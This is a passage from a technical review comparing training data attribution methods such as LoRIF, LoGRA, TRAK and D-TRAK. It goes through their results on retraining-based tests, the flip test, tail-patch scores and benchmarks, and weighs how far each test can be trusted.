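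SOURCE led the methods available in 2024. Since then, ASTRA has improved the curvature calculation in influence functions, and MAGIC has applied exact unrolled differentiation to a single fixed run. The CIFAR-10 result is still a useful warning about comparing tests, but it is no longer a basis for choosing a method.

### Three tests of two similar methods

Li, Le and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on LoRIF and LoGRA, using GPT2-small and WikiText-103. For the LDS, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the 232,585 training passages and averaged over 487 queries. They included four other methods in this test:

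| Method | LDS | Time to score all 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, a method similar to LoGRA | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Embedding similarity | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

LoRIF's lead over LoGRA is 0.031. In the leave-one-out test, on a much smaller training set, it was 0.032.

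For group removal, Li, Le and colleagues used the full training set again. They deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked passages for ten queries and retrained with three seeds. The table shows the change in perplexity, which should be positive after removing the highest-ranked passages and negative after removing the lowest-ranked ones.

| Passages removed | Top removed: LoRIF | Top removed: LoGRA | Difference, 95% interval | Bottom removed: LoRIF | Bottom removed: LoGRA | Difference, 95% interval |
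|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.06 to 0.25 | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.13 to −0.02 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −0.06 to 0.58 | −2.65 | −2.50 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | 0.02 to 0.86 | −4.25 | −4.14 | −0.15 to −0.06 |

LoRIF does slightly better in seven of the eight comparisons. It does worse when the top 128 passages are removed, but the interval there includes zero, so the difference could be noise or a real weakness at the very top of LoRIF's ranking. More queries would narrow the interval, but group removal needs many training runs. The ten queries already required 2 methods × 2 directions × 4 sizes × 10 queries × 3 seeds = 480 runs, nearly as many as the 500 used for the LDS results on 487 queries.

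Li, Le and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so training on a smaller dataset meant fewer updates. The changes in perplexity therefore also include the effect of shorter training. This doesn't bias the comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA, because both deletions shorten training equally.

The agreement between the three tests is only somewhat reassuring, because LoRIF and LoGRA both compute influence functions from projected gradients and so probably make similar mistakes. Running all three tests on influence functions and embedding similarity would be a harder check, because these methods estimate different things.

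The order also depends on the settings. At a medium storage budget, LoGRA had an LDS of 0.214 and LoRIF 0.207, although LoRIF needed only about a ninth of the storage. In the main comparison, LoRIF's LDS ranged from 0.139 to 0.343 depending on how strongly it compressed the gradients, which is a much wider range than the gap between the two methods.

### A better score from the wrong gradient

Two tests can also agree on a result that theory does not explain. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, studied models that generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, such a model receives an image mixed with random noise ε and produces an estimate ε̂ of that noise. Its loss is the squared distance between the two:

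‖ε̂ − ε‖²

The obvious way to apply TRAK is to use the gradient of this loss, which is also the quantity Zheng and colleagues wanted to attribute. Their variant, D-TRAK, instead uses the gradient of ‖ε̂‖², the squared size of the estimate, which does not depend on whether the estimate is right.

They compared the two methods by LDS, with three seeds per subset. For each of 60 generated images, they also removed the 1,000 highest-ranked training images, retrained, and regenerated the image from the same random seed. A larger distance from the original image, or a lower similarity to it measured with the image model CLIP, means the removal had more effect. The table gives results for generated images.

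| Dataset | D-TRAK's lead in LDS | Median distance: TRAK | Median distance: D-TRAK | Median similarity: TRAK | Median similarity: D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, two classes of CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 5.90 | 8.97 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | 0.068 | 11.02 | 15.07 | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2, paintings | 0.065 | 168.37 | 187.61 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

D-TRAK ranked first in both tests on all three datasets. Better score sizes alone could explain its LDS result, but not its top-k removal result, which depends only on the order of the scores. D-TRAK must therefore also have selected more influential images. The two tests used different measurements, the loss for the LDS and the generated image for top-k removal.

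The removal test uses an unsigned distance, so it counts any change in the generated image. D-TRAK may therefore have selected training images that affect everything the model generates, with no special connection to the query. Zheng and colleagues compared both methods with random removal, which doesn't rule this out. Measuring how much each deletion changed the images for other queries would show whether it happened.

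Noise in TRAK's scores explains part of the gap. The loss is an average over many noise levels, and methods estimate its gradient from a sample of them. On CIFAR-2 test images, increasing the sample from 10 levels to 1,000 raised TRAK's LDS from 0.107 to 0.224 and D-TRAK's from 0.248 to 0.324. TRAK gained more, but D-TRAK scored higher with 10 levels than TRAK did with 1,000.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's gradient preserves more information about how the estimate depends on the parameters, but they do not claim to have a satisfactory theory. When they mixed the two noise terms in different proportions, the LDS was lowest for the mixture corresponding to TRAK and rose as they moved away from it in either direction. The advantage is therefore less likely to be an accident of one particular formula.

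These results are from 2023, for small diffusion models and one fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, so the scores are dated. They still show that a sound derivation doesn't guarantee that a method will predict the results of retraining well.

### Scores that measure uncertainty

In Tailor and colleagues' experiments, the ranking depends heavily on the task. Their methods estimate how training images affect the model's uncertainty about a query. The methods approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. InfoLoss looks for a group of images whose removal from the full training set would increase the uncertainty most. InfoGain looks for a group that would reduce it most if the model were trained on that group alone. Both choose images one at a time, accounting for those already chosen.

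In a footnote, Tailor and colleagues say their criteria are "only indirectly related to accuracy", whereas influence functions directly target the rise in loss that a flip test depends on. They included the flip test because it has become standard. They then ran two more tasks on CIFAR-10. One was to find the stamped training images responsible for an error, as described earlier, and the other was to select a small training set from which a new network could learn.

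| Method | Flip test | Responsible images found in the top 50 | Accuracy after training on 500 selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGain | Best at small and medium sizes | 97.4% | 35.3% |
| InfoLoss | Best at the largest size | 100% | Well below InfoGain |
| TRAK | Close to the best | 0.9% | 15.7% |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Below TRAK | 5.8% | 23.2% |
| Random selection | Not comparable | 1.1% | 30.8% |

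TRAK did well in the flip test but not in the other two tasks, and the training set it selected was far worse than a random one. Tailor and colleagues found that the established methods selected poor training sets partly because they chose too many images from some classes and too few from others. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved all of these methods considerably, and the best often did better than InfoLoss. The established methods still did worse than InfoGain, which avoids choosing several images that supply the same information.

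InfoLoss and InfoGain use the same gradients and the same Gaussian process, but InfoLoss was better at finding the responsible images and much worse at selecting a training set. The difference must come mainly from which images each method favors. InfoLoss favors images that the full dataset cannot easily replace, while InfoGain favors images that are useful without the rest.

Their main experiments do not include the LDS, on which these methods would do poorly. For a single image, the scores measure the size of an effect but not its direction. If the true effects on the ship's margin are spread symmetrically around zero, and a method gives each image the exact size of its effect without the sign, the correlation between scores and effects is zero, and so is the expected LDS. The flip test is easier for these methods because Tailor and colleagues allowed only images of the query's own class,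 most of which probably support the correct prediction. A method that ignores sign could therefore rank first on the flip test and fail on the LDS, even without any noise.

### One gradient step in place of retraining

Models with billions of parameters are too large to retrain hundreds of times. For these, Li, Le and colleagues use the tail-patch score, which they credit to Chang and colleagues:

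1. Take the k training examples that a method ranks highest for a query.
2. Starting from the finished model, take one gradient step on these examples.
3. Measure how much the probability of the query's text increases.

They used the k examples as a single batch. The original version takes a separate step on each example and averages the results.

To check the score against retraining, they plotted it against LDS for a range of methods and settings on GPT2-small (124 million parameters). The points lay close to a straight line, except those for embedding similarity. They suggest this is because embedding similarity ignores gradients, so it doesn't find the examples that change the parameters most in a single step.

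If they are right, the exception is a serious limitation, because the tail-patch score favours gradient methods for a reason unrelated to removal. The alignment is good evidence that the score can compare versions of similar gradient methods, but weak evidence that it can compare a gradient method with any other kind.

They then used the tail-patch score on two much larger models, attributing responses to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning:

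| Model | Method | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Embedding similarity | 0.144% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient dot product | 0.411% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 0.546% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, strongly compressed | 0.495% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 0.177% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, two projection sizes | 0.262% and 0.391% |

The rankings at 7 and 70 billion parameters are not backed by retraining. The larger model has over 500 times as many parameters as the one on which Li, Le and colleagues checked the score. The scores also can't be compared between models, because the researchers chose a different learning rate and number of examples for each (8 examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus).

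Taking another training step on an example is not the reverse of never having trained on it. If a language model has memorised a passage so well that its loss on the passage is almost zero, the gradient is almost zero too, so another step changes very little, even if training without the passage would have produced a different answer.

In theory, a very small, plain gradient step should favour the gradient dot product over every other method. Such a step changes the query's loss by approximately

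−η · (average dot product of the query's gradient with those of the k examples)

where η is the learning rate. Choosing the k largest dot products makes the loss fall as far as possible. On OLMo, however, the gradient dot product scored lower than LoGRA. The compression of the gradients may have distorted the dot products, the step may have been too large for the approximation, or the optimiser may have rescaled the gradients. Repeating the test with uncompressed gradients and several step sizes on GPT2-small would show which of these matters. It would also show whether the alignment with LDS depends on a particular learning rate.

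### Relevance, tasks and synthetic facts

Li, Le and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the top training example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). LoRIF averaged 3.04 on OLMo and 2.91 on Apertus, compared with 2.49 and 2.24 for LoGRA. This approach is larger in scale and more systematic than manual inspection, and the ratings are useful for someone who wants readable examples. However, they measure resemblance, and the experiment did not compare them with retraining at any model size.

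*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, scores attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and finding the training text behind a factual answer. No single method was best on all three tasks. Data selection involves training on the chosen examples, so it does test how they affect a model. But Tailor and colleagues found that the best examples to keep can differ from the best to remove. The other two tasks compare the scores with known labels or source texts, so success on them doesn't show that a method can predict the results of retraining.

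The synthetic fact test in *Bergson* also has a known answer, the training texts that logically entail the fact. The test therefore takes little compute to run on large models and is less subjective than a relevance rating. However, a model may have learned the fact mainly from one of these texts rather than from all of them. The paper's LDS results check its attribution methods against retrained GPT-2 models, but they don't show that fact retrieval can substitute for retraining on larger models. One could test this directly by deleting the entailing texts for one invented fact and retraining a small model. If the model still knew the fact, the list of entailing texts would be incomplete.
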